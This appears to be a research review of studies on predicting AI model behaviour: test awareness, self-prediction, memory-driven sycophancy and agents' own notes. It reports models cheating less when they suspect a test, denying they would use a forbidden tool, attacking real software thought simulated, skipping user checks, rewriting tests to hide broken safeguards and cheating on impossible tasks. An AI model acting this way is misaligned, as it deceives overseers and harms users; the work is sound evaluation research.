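The effect could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, and it suspects one in 96% of test runs. If testers see no misbehaviour in 3,000 runs, only about 120 of them are informative about ordinary use. The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of misbehaviour then rises from 0.1% to 2.5%. This is a worst case, and AISI's figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, since a model can consider that it is being tested without changing its behaviour.

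Some models, however, do behave differently when they recognise a test. According to Hobbhahn, covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that offers an easy chance to cheat and added one line describing it as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Across a set of similar tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated roughly 10% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet it exploited a flaw in an ordinary coding task, and peralice's impression was that it lied and exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 did. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative, but it suggests how good scores on tests that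 a model can recognise could make a forecast too favourable.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. The gap between test and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. For example, an agent that mistakes a blocked command for a test of persistence might look for a way around it.

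This may also explain part of what peralice found, because the added line mentioned agent behaviour and so hinted at what the benchmark measured. Developers need to compare test behaviour with real behaviour for each model, because they can't assume that real behaviour will be somewhat worse and adjust for that. OpenAI has begun to track the difference.

Bad behaviour in a test can help developers forecast behaviour after release. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during a security test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated. A model that mistakes real people for simulated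 ones in a test could make the same mistake after release.

Replaying real conversations avoids most of the cues that reveal a test. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2–26.8% of samples from artificial alignment tests. On this measure and two others, the rate in replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. Newer models may be better at recognising a replay, particularly one with simulated tools. Developers still need artificial tests for dangerous situations that rarely occur in ordinary conversations, and models recognise these tests most easily.

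## Can a model predict its own behaviour?

Tests take the most work to build for long tasks that involve tools and several participants. It takes a developer much less work to describe such a situation to a model and ask what it would do. The answer is most useful if it contains information about that particular model that an outsider could not have guessed.

A model can predict its own behaviour correctly without using any information specific to itself. Suppose nine in ten AI assistants refuse to help forge a prescription. A model that predicts it will refuse will probably be right, even if it is only repeating what people have written about AI assistants. A fair test therefore compares the model's predictions about itself with guesses based on how assistants behave in general.

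### Self-reports against a generic guess

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made this comparison on nine evaluations covering demographic bias, knowledge, sycophancy, reward hacking, lying under pressure and several kinds of misconduct by agents. They tested six small and medium-sized models, and tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, for twelve model entries in total.

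Each evaluation has many conditions. The researchers measured how often a model behaved in a certain way in each condition, then correlated the model's predicted rates with the measured ones. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the measured rates, and 0 means they are unrelated. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition also scores 0, because its predictions don't show where the behaviour is more likely.

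Chance limits how high the correlation can go. With 20 questions in a condition, a true rate of 30% can easily be measured as 20% or 40%, so even perfect forecasts of the true rates would not correlate perfectly with the measured ones. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this limit, called the noise ceiling, for each model on each evaluation. They dropped 15 of the 108 combinations, either because the measurements were too noisy or because the model never misbehaved, leaving no variation to predict.

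In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a model answers multiple-choice questions in an academic subject, and a user then insists that a different option is correct. The model is asked to predict how often it will abandon a correct answer in each subject. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject, so its self-report scored 0. In the paper's printed example, it also predicted 0% for "a capable AI assistant". After seeing the exact questions, it ranked the subjects slightly better, with a correlation of +0.20. The average behaviour of the other models, which uses no input from Llama, had a correlation of +0.37.

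The table gives the average correlations across all the evaluations.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's real rates |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, question about itself | +0.04 |
| Same description, question about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's own record in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Same record, read by a different model | +0.28 |
| Exact test items, question about itself | +0.24 |
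| Same items, question about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Same items, other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | +0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. The gap between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be chance, so the two questions did about equally well. A model's predictions from the exact items also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (+0.25 against +0.27). The last row is a less fair comparison because it depends on existing test results from other models. The generic question is the realistic alternative for a situation that nobody has tested.

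A poor self-prediction counts against self-knowledge only if the model differs from others in the first place. To estimate how much of the reliable variation is specific to one model, Blandfort and Pawar used

share = 1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.8 and c is 0.9, the share is 21%. It was only about 4% for knowledge, since models mostly find the same subjects hard. It reached about 97% for an evaluation in which an airline's service agent faces customers who demand changes that company policy forbids. Self-prediction had the most to offer there, yet even with the exact items it managed only +0.11. This result is less decisive than it looks, because the evaluation had just seven test conditions and the models saw only the opening of each long interaction.

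One result hinted that models have some information specific to themselves. When they were given the exact items, their self-predictions added a little to what the other models' average already explained (a partial correlation of +0.12). Some of that could come from reading the items well, which an outsider could also do. In the development data, models also seemed better at predicting themselves on two of the evaluations, but this advantage disappeared in the final test. The researchers had preregistered 13 predictions, and this advantage was one of the three that failed.

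### A flattering answer

Asking a model about itself changed its predictions but did not make them more accurate. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models predicted rates for themselves that were on average 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for AI agents in general. When models were given the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On the knowledge evaluation, where a high score is better, they predicted higher scores for themselves than for AI agents in general.

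The clearest denials came in PropensityBench, which puts an agent under pressure to use a forbidden tool. All twelve entries predicted that they would never use it. GPT-5.5 in both settings and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning never did, but the other nine entries used it in roughly 42% of cases. A developer could not have used these predictions to tell the two groups apart, because they were identical.

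Explaining what a test involves can make a model's denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction of its own reward hacking fell from 75% to 0% once the prompt explained that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points. Models seem to answer "would you?" by stating a policy, whereas they answer a question about assistants in general by estimating how often the behaviour occurs.

Blandfort and Pawar therefore recommend the generic question where direct measurement is impossible. It removes much of the downward bias but doesn't reduce the average error. Given only a description, models missed the true rate by an average of 27 points with the generic question and 25 points with the question about themselves. On reward hacking, the generic answers were on average 31 points too high, while the self-reports were 2 points too low.

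The frontier models were not detectably better than the smaller models at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations suitable for this comparison, their self-reports scored 0.02 higher (95% interval −0.12 to +0.17), so a modest improvement with scale remains possible. Where the larger models did predict themselves better, they also predicted other models better.

### Evidence that models know something about themselves

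Philosophers use the term privileged access for the special relation people have to their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without watching yourself eat. If a model had something similar, it should predict itself better than an equally well-informed outsider.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found this advantage in an earlier generation of models. The researchers asked models about simple properties of a reply they had not yet given, such as the second character of their continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have written "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". Before any training on this task, models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o to predict Llama, each on 30,000 examples of Llama's behaviour.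 On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o. The advantage also held in reverse, with GPT-4o at 49.4% on itself and Llama at 36.6% on GPT-4o.

In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that contained no questions about the model itself. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model internally simulates the start of its reply and identifies the property it was asked about.

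*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers another explanation for this kind of advantage. Two models with different training data may be hard for each other to imitate, so another model that is more similar to the target might predict it as well as the target predicts itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage when it trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each model's predictions about itself were only as accurate as those of the other model, which had trained on the same data.

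More recent models show some advantage without special training. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, asked models to predict, for example, a particular word in their next reply or which side they would take in an ethical dilemma. Models were generally better at predicting themselves than other models were at predicting them (p = 0.021). Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 could also partly predict the choice it would make after reasoning. But the paper's analysis of a smaller model suggests that asking for a prediction spreads the model's attention more widely over the dilemma, so the request may just prompt a more careful answer.

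*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models can detect changes to their own internal activity. Lindsey recorded the activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a Claude model during an unrelated conversation. He asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

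Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the models detect. They added trials that used a prompt to push a model towards a concept, without directly altering its internal activity. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, so they may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, so it is unknown whether this explains his result. Even a model that reliably detected injections would be reporting only on its current activity, and a developer would still need evidence that this ability helps to forecast behaviour in other situations.

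### Explanations and stated values

A model's account of a decision it has just made can be more informative than a forecast. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models judge cases such as whether a patient had heart disease, then explain their answers. Five other models predicted each model's answer to a similar case that differed in at most two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure of success was

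gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors that an explanation removes, so raising accuracy from 80% to 85% is a gain of 25%. Gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from another model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This is good evidence that a model's own explanations contained information specific to it, because generic accounts of why an assistant might give that answer would not explain the difference.

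But some explanations were badly misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

Stated preferences can also predict behaviour. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five models which of 72 potential donation recipients they preferred. In separate conversations, the models advised a user on which of two recipients to support. The rankings from the two tasks correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to advise on recipients they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

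The link between preferences and behaviour was weaker when the behaviour was less like the original question. When the researchers told models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for a recipient, two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did the opposite, and two showed no clear effect. On complex agentic tasks, preferences made no detectable difference. Donation advice also nearly restates the preference, and the study did not check whether another model's preferences would predict it equally well.

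Other work has found similar limits. Tim's *brief explorations in llm value rankings* found that value rankings mostly matched behaviour in a small set of simulated conversations, but rewording borderline requests to appeal to a model's preferred values generally didn't change whether it refused them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model gave heavy weight to the environment in questionnaire-style choices but much less in strategic games. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) also warn that forcing a model to choose between two options mixes its preferences with artefacts of the question.

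### One reply or a general tendency

Models can predict their own behaviour mainly when asked about a single prompt with a short answer, or about a case very close to one they have just decided. They mostly fail when asked about a rate across many situations. Binder and colleagues had already seen signs of this. Their models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of a reply or the name of a story's main character. In predicting whether Llama would change its answer when challenged, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time.

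Blandfort and Pawar tested the difference by fine-tuning four models, on 30,000 examples each, to predict properties of their own replies, as Binder and colleagues had done. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on new prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its self-reported rates barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. The other three models showed the same pattern.

Training a model to report its own measured rates can also change those rates, because its self-descriptions and behaviour depend on the same parameters. Suppose a model gives in to pushback 30% of the time, and a developer trains it to report 30%. If the training also lowers the rate to 15%, the model's report is out of date. Retraining it to report 15% could change the rate again.

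Blandfort and Pawar saw such shifts when they trained models on the models' own measured rates of answering "yes" to families of questions. They tracked how much more often a model endorsed a behaviour when that meant answering "yes" rather than "no". Training moved this gap by about 27 percentage points in Llama and 5 in Gemma. Training can also make a model easier for outsiders to predict. On the demographic bias evaluation, the correlation for Llama's self-reports rose by 0.22, while the correlation for the other models' average rose by 0.13. More than half of the apparent gain in self-knowledge could reflect Llama becoming more like other models.

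The researchers tentatively suggest that a model computes the start of its reply while processing a prompt, so training only has to connect that information to an answer about the reply. No single run, however, computes how often the model gives in across hundreds of conversations. If they are right, self-prediction works best on single short prompts, where developers need it least because they can simply run the model. They propose testing the explanation by looking for a model's behaviour rates in its internal activity, which would show whether the model lacks the information or has it but doesn't report it.

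## Does remembering the user change what a model says?

A developer can find out how a model answers a short prompt by running it. With persistent memory, however, what the user types is only part of the prompt, which may also include the user's job, health problems and political opinions from conversations months earlier.

### How a memory reaches the model

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, write the usual process as three steps:

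M = Extract(D)

R(q) = Retrieve(q, M)

y = G(q, R(q))

D is the record of past conversations. Extract is usually a language model that turns these conversations into short statements, such as "the user is vegetarian", which form the memory bank M. When the user asks a new question q, a search program picks out the related statements R(q), and the chatbot G writes its reply y using q and R(q). Many chatbots appear to leave out the search. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that they usually add a fixed set of memories to the context at the start of every conversation.

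Memory leaves the model's parameters unchanged but gives it a different context for each user. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 30% of the time overall, because half of its users have profiles that lower the rate to 5% and the other half have profiles that raise it to 55%. The 30% figure would be accurate for the service as a whole but off by 25 percentage points for every user. Yet runs for the same user would be more consistent on average. Two of them would have the same outcome 70.5% of the time, compared with 58% for runs from two users picked at random.

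Users choose little of what goes into these profiles. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from people who had requested their own data under European privacy law and donated it to research. Only 4% of the entries followed an explicit request to remember or forget something. About half contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure when making career decisions. Most entries (84%) were directly grounded in what the user had said. Users can read, edit and delete their entries, but an outside tester normally can't see them.

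### The same question, before and after

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much earlier text changes a model's position. The researchers asked models a question, gave them a task, and then asked the question again. In one task, the model debated another model for ten rounds. In others, it read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or researched them on the web. The researchers also had the model choose between tools whose use implied a position, as choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the position changed, with stated answers before the slash and tool choices after it.

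| Model | Debate | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |

Geng and colleagues measured the 54.7% for GPT-5 in debates where an opponent was trying to change its answer. The debates covered safety requests that one model had accepted and another had refused, along with moral dilemmas on which models often disagree, so the figure is not a rate for ordinary questions. The reading and research tasks used 51 political survey questions instead, so the drop from 54.7% to 1.7% doesn't isolate the effect of debating. The research software tended to keep short excerpts and summaries, which left the model with much less text than in the reading task.

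Some answers would change even if the model read nothing. If a model picks one option 90% of the time, two independent answers differ 18% of the time. The percentages in the table include this background rate, so chance could account for many of the smaller ones.

The direction of the changes is better evidence of an effect, because models tended to move towards the politics of the text they had read. GPT-5's share of conservative answers, initially 21.6%, rose by 7.2 points after conservative texts and fell by 1.4 points after progressive ones. The fall was smaller partly because GPT-5 had fewer conservative answers that could change. Both net shifts are well below the 13.5% of answers that changed, so many changes must have cancelled out.

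Geng and colleagues could not easily trace the effect to particular passages. In a smaller test, 90% of Grok 4's answers changed after it read conservative texts. When they blanked out up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic, the figure stayed between 83% and 90%. Other sentences may have expressed the same outlook without mentioning the topic. A forecaster who searched a long context for remarks about gun control could therefore miss much of what influences the model's answer on that topic.

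### Agreement with the user

In those experiments, the model read the full text directly, without memory software. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared full conversations with memory profiles. Thirty-eight US students used a chatbot for two weeks and sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten new personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

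The table gives the rate of sycophantic replies with no context, followed by the estimated change in percentage points when the model was given a student's history or a profile drawn from it.

| Model | No context | Full history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
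| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Agreement rose consistently, but apparently not because of who the user was. In three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the long history it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the information about the student. Even unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three models. In the two models where the researchers checked, how well the model had understood the student's personality made no detectable difference.

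Students rated how closely a model's explanations of policy topics matched their own political views. Giving the model a student's history made no significant difference on average, but when the model could infer the student's views accurately, the match was closer by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

The researchers built the profiles themselves, because companies don't offer their chatbots' memory features to outside software. Those features may behave differently, although OpenAI also believes memory sometimes made GPT-4o's flattery worse in April 2025.

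### What extraction leaves out

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. The researchers generated conversations in which a user expresses a plausible but mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality. A model then answered a related question, given either the full conversation or the memories that one of the systems had extracted from it. The researchers measured how often the model switched to the user's mistaken answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context.

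On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the full conversation. With extracted memories, the rate was 18.1% for Zep, 34.3% for MemOS and 41.2% for Mem0. The rates for science and medicine were below 4% in every case. The moral questions came from a collection that excludes controversial norms, so the correct answers had broad support.

Extraction often keeps the user's mistake but drops the assistant's objections, which the full conversation includes. When the assistant criticised the user's belief instead of supporting it, the rate for Zep fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, while the rate for Mem0 fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. Zep's memories seem to preserve more of what the assistant said. When the user then accepted the criticism, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%, presumably because the correction was now part of what the user had said.

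Presentation also affects how often models switch to the mistaken moral answer. Averaged over the tests, they switched 31.2% of the time when they saw extracted memories under the usual memory prompt, and 20.0% when they saw the same memories formatted as a chat history. The memory prompt also raised the rate for the full conversation, from 12.6% under a minimal prompt to 21.4%.

Bensal and colleagues tested three fixes for Mem0. Warning the model that memories might contain misconceptions lowered the rate on moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%. Including the assistant's words when extracting memories lowered it to 20.3%, and replacing the extracted statements with a prose summary of both sides lowered it to 12.8%. The summary was about as short as ordinary memories, and accuracy on a separate recall test rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%.

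Neither of the two stronger fixes is ready for a product. Mem0 often recorded the assistant's corrections as the user's own opinions, so its memories attributed contradictory views to the same person. The summaries had no way to reconcile old information with new, and Bensal and colleagues expect them to get worse as conversations accumulate. The results still show that much of the sycophancy came from how the memory system was designed and could be reduced without changing the model.

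### When a memory should count

Preventing memories from influencing the model would also remove their benefits. A vegetarian who asks for recipes, for example, presumably wants the model to remember their diet. In Bensal and colleagues' conversations where the user was right, Mem0 and MemOS led the model to correct about 87% of its initial errors on moral questions.

Xiang and colleagues try to separate cases where a user's remembered preferences should influence an answer from cases where they shouldn't. A user's love of a city is not evidence that it is a country's capital, and a user's taste for concise writing shouldn't shorten a team report that needs detail. But a recommendation should reflect the user's current tastes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of factual questions correctly without memory, and between 56% and 63% with memory, depending on which of seven memory systems it used.

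Many errors occurred even though the software had retrieved the relevant memory. This was true of 61–62% of errors for three of the systems when paired with the small model Qwen3-8B. When the user's preference had changed, a system called A-Mem supplied both the old and the new version almost 99% of the time, but the model answered only 24% of those questions correctly.

Pulipaka and colleagues report much higher failure rates. Across 18 models, the median was 53% for bringing memories into unrelated subjects and 97.8% for sycophancy. The researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a failure if any of three replies was bad, so these rates don't estimate everyday behaviour. If each reply had an independent 60% chance of being bad, a model would fail this test 94% of the time. The comparison between models is more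 informative. GPT-5.2 brought memories into unrelated subjects in 4% of cases and a Qwen3 reasoning model did so in 91%, so the choice of model can matter a great deal.

Filtering memories reduces both failures, but it also stops models from using helpful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only memories that were sufficiently similar to the question. At the strictest setting, intrusion fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, which is close to having no memory at all. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, a general instruction to be careful with memories helped when a memory conflicted with evidence, but it lowered scores for useful personalisation by 13 to 21 points.

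Users don't consistently prefer personalised answers. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, written with and without memories about them. They preferred the version with memory 38.7% of the time and the version without it 41.9% of the time, and otherwise rated the two about equal. When the model was instructed to personalise as much as possible, the shares were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had selected pairs in which memory made a substantial difference, so users might care less about memory in a typical exchange. In a five-day trial with 992 people, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (*Tailored to you*, 2026) found that repeated use did more than personalisation to change how competent, useful and close the AI seemed.

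Automated judges preferred the versions with memory much more often than users did. A developer who relied on such judges for feedback could train a model to bring up personal details more than users want.

### Different reasons for a similar answer

Memory can also change the reasoning in a reply while the final answer remains plausible. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 422 questions that call for judgement but shouldn't depend on who is asking. To each question they added a short self-description giving one of ten attributes of the user, such as age, occupation or disability. A language model then labelled every step of the reasoning with one of 11 values, such as practical efficiency or a form of harm prevention.

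One of their two measures lines up the labels from two replies in order, counts the mismatches and divides by the length of the longer sequence. If one reply reasons from protection to practicality to social duty, and another from personal feeling to practicality to social duty, the distance is one third. Since two replies to an identical prompt also differ, Fang and colleagues compared the distance with that background level:

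d = (μ_memory − μ_noise) / σ_noise

Here μ_memory is the average distance with the self-description, μ_noise is the average without it, and σ_noise is the standard deviation without it. Filler words and stray punctuation did not significantly increase the distance, but disclosing a major life event, such as a bereavement, increased it by 78% in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 23% in the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The measure therefore seems to respond to meaning, not just any change in the prompt.

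For the ten attributes, the effects ranged from about 0.35 to 0.98 across four models. If the distances follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.35 means the average reply with the self-description is further from the original than 64% of replies without it, and an effect of 0.98 means it is further than 84%. The change is clear on average, but it would often be impossible to tell from a single reply whether memory had altered the reasoning.

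Transgender status and disability usually had the largest effects, and age and education had some of the smaller ones. A developer could use this ranking to decide which profiles to test first. But the distance measures only how much replies changed, so it can't show whether replies to disabled users all shifted towards the same values or towards different ones.

Further training reduced the drift in three models of 2 to 4 billion parameters but didn't remove it. Fang and colleagues used DPO and a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded replies that followed a reference line of reasoning. In the best result for each model, the average distance fell from 0.309 to 0.186 in Gemma 2, from 0.249 to 0.215 in Phi-4-mini, and from 0.242 to 0.204 in Qwen3-4B. Some of the remaining distance is ordinary variation, which training need not remove.

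No single method worked best for all three models, and the methods had side effects. The version of Qwen3-4B with the least drift followed strict formatting instructions 47% of the time, down from 53%. In Phi-4-mini, reinforcement learning made replies more helpful according to human raters, but made the model 15 points worse at ignoring irrelevant details about the user.

### Could someone who read the profile forecast the change?

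The direction of many changes is easy to guess. If a profile contains a mistaken belief, the model will probably move towards it, and in several models any profile makes a flattering reply to a personal dilemma more likely. The content of the memories also affects how often they intrude on other subjects. When Pulipaka and colleagues swapped memories between test cases, failures became 2 to 12 times rarer.

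It is much harder to predict which answers will change. Bensal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a model would abandon a correct answer, using the question, the stored memories or both. In most cases the AUC was below 0.70, where guessing would score 0.5. The exception was Mem0 on moral questions, where the memories alone gave an AUC above 0.70. A person or a stronger model might do better, because the classifiers used DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, and had only a few hundred questions.

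A developer who has the profile can directly estimate its effect on a particular question by running the model many times with the profile and many times without it. The test must include the whole pipeline, though, because a slightly different wording of the question could cause the search program to retrieve different memories. A user who reads the full list of stored memories may not know which of them reached the model for a given reply.

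Such an estimate also applies only to the profile as it was during the test. The test may need repeating whenever the software adds an entry, and ChatGPT adds almost all of its entries without the user asking.

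## Do an agent's own notes change what it does?

A chatbot's memories mostly describe the user. An agent also keeps notes about how to work, such as which steps a user wants skipped or how it fixed a problem last time. When it acts on such a note, it can delete files or move money, often with nobody watching. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested whether notes from harmless sessions make agents behave worse in later ones.

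### Permission for a small chore

In the first experiment, an agent gets one of 20 routine coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asks for confirmation, the user dismisses the question with a reply like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finishes the chore and writes a note with its memory tool. The researchers then open a new session, put the note in the context and give the agent a different task with a hidden problem. In 200 scenarios, the agent should check with the user before going ahead. In another 100, no user is available, but an optional check would reveal the problem. A judge model rated the stakes at a median of 2 out of 10 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks.

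In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked before deleting some benchmark results, and the user told it to go ahead. It then saved a note that the user did not want it to ask before taking actions. In a later session, a user asked it to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. It raised the problem in all ten runs without the note and applied the configuration in all ten runs with it. A developer who tested the model only without memory would not have seen this change.

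Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the required check before acting in under 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66–81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35–58%, depending on the type of task. All the notes came from coding tasks, but the rates were about as high on everyday tasks, such as cancelling a care visit. The users had only asked the agent to stop interrupting them, but agents also skipped checks they could have run without disturbing anyone.

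### Writing too broadly and reading too broadly

Liang and colleagues separate two errors that could produce this result. An agent overgeneralises when writing if the memory it saves, as worded, covers situations where the user's instruction from the original session doesn't apply. It overgeneralises when reading if it acts on a memory in a situation that neither the instruction nor the memory's wording covers.

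Their minimal example has one context, c₀, in which acting without asking is fine. Everywhere else it does harm. The agent can write either of two notes:

m_full = (act, c₀)

m_gist = (act, ·)

The first note keeps the condition, while the second drops it. An agent that follows its notes exactly does no harm with the first note. With the second, its rate of harmful actions equals P(x ≠ c₀), the share of later situations that differ from the original one. If 30% of its later tasks differ from the original, it acts harmfully 30% of the time, even though the note is still right for the original task. An agent that overgeneralises when reading its notes could do harm even with the first one.

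A raw transcript of the session is the history itself, so its wording can't be too broad, and any harm it causes must come from how the model reads it. Transcripts raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60% in Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so reading alone can cause a lot of harm. Notes usually raised the rate more. On single-item tasks, it was 4 to 20 times as high with notes as with transcripts. The difference disappeared for Sonnet 4.6 when it had to apply a batch of supposedly reviewed decisions, one of which was harmful. It then acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either kind of memory. The researchers don't know why batches have this effect.

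Developers may not be able to catch the problem by reading the notes, because how much a note permitted did not consistently predict how often agents acted unsafely. Liang and colleagues had a model rate 599 notes on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. It rated 93% of them as broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average. Notes in the lower three levels led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, and those at the top level 86%. GPT-5.6, the only model in the study from outside the Claude family, wrote much narrower notes, but they still made it less safe on every set of tasks.

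At most 7% of the notes were rated as narrow as the original instruction, so the audit provides little evidence about what a properly limited note would do. The wording of the notes did matter in one test with Sonnet 4.6. When its memory file already contained a long, harmless profile of the user, the model wrote fewer notes as standing rules, and its average rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%. The notes that did state a standing rule were as harmful as before.

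### Kindness, strictness and repaired tests

The agent's notes from conversations about feedback also affected how it judged unrelated work. Some users told it about a painful event and asked for kindness, and others complained that soft feedback had missed their mistakes. After a request for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. After a request for strictness, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. The limits of the original request are less clear here than with the coding chores, because a user who asked for strict feedback might well want a harsher tone next time, though presumably not invented flaws.

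In a third experiment, agents repaired outdated software tests. The code was correct and the agents could not edit it, so updating the test was the right fix. After ten such sessions, the researchers gave the agents a correct test and code with a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. The agents should have left the test failing and reported the fault. Agents with their own notes often changed the test to make it pass, usually by rewriting it to expect the faulty result. The rewritten test would then fail if someone later fixed the code.

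They also tried ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The table gives percentages of runs with no memory, with a transcript and with a note, in that order. The last column is the change in cheating, in percentage points, when the agent had notes.

| Model | Acted unsafely on coding tasks | Hid a broken safeguard | Cheating on ImpossibleBench |
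|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 / 33 / 81 | 11 / 45 / 78 | +4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 6 / 9 / 38 | 3 / 1 / 82 | +16 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0 / 11 / 49 | 12 / 9 / 77 | +19 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1 / 14 / 15 | 5 / 1 / 41 | +45 |
| Fable 5 | 0 / 2 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 5 | +1 |

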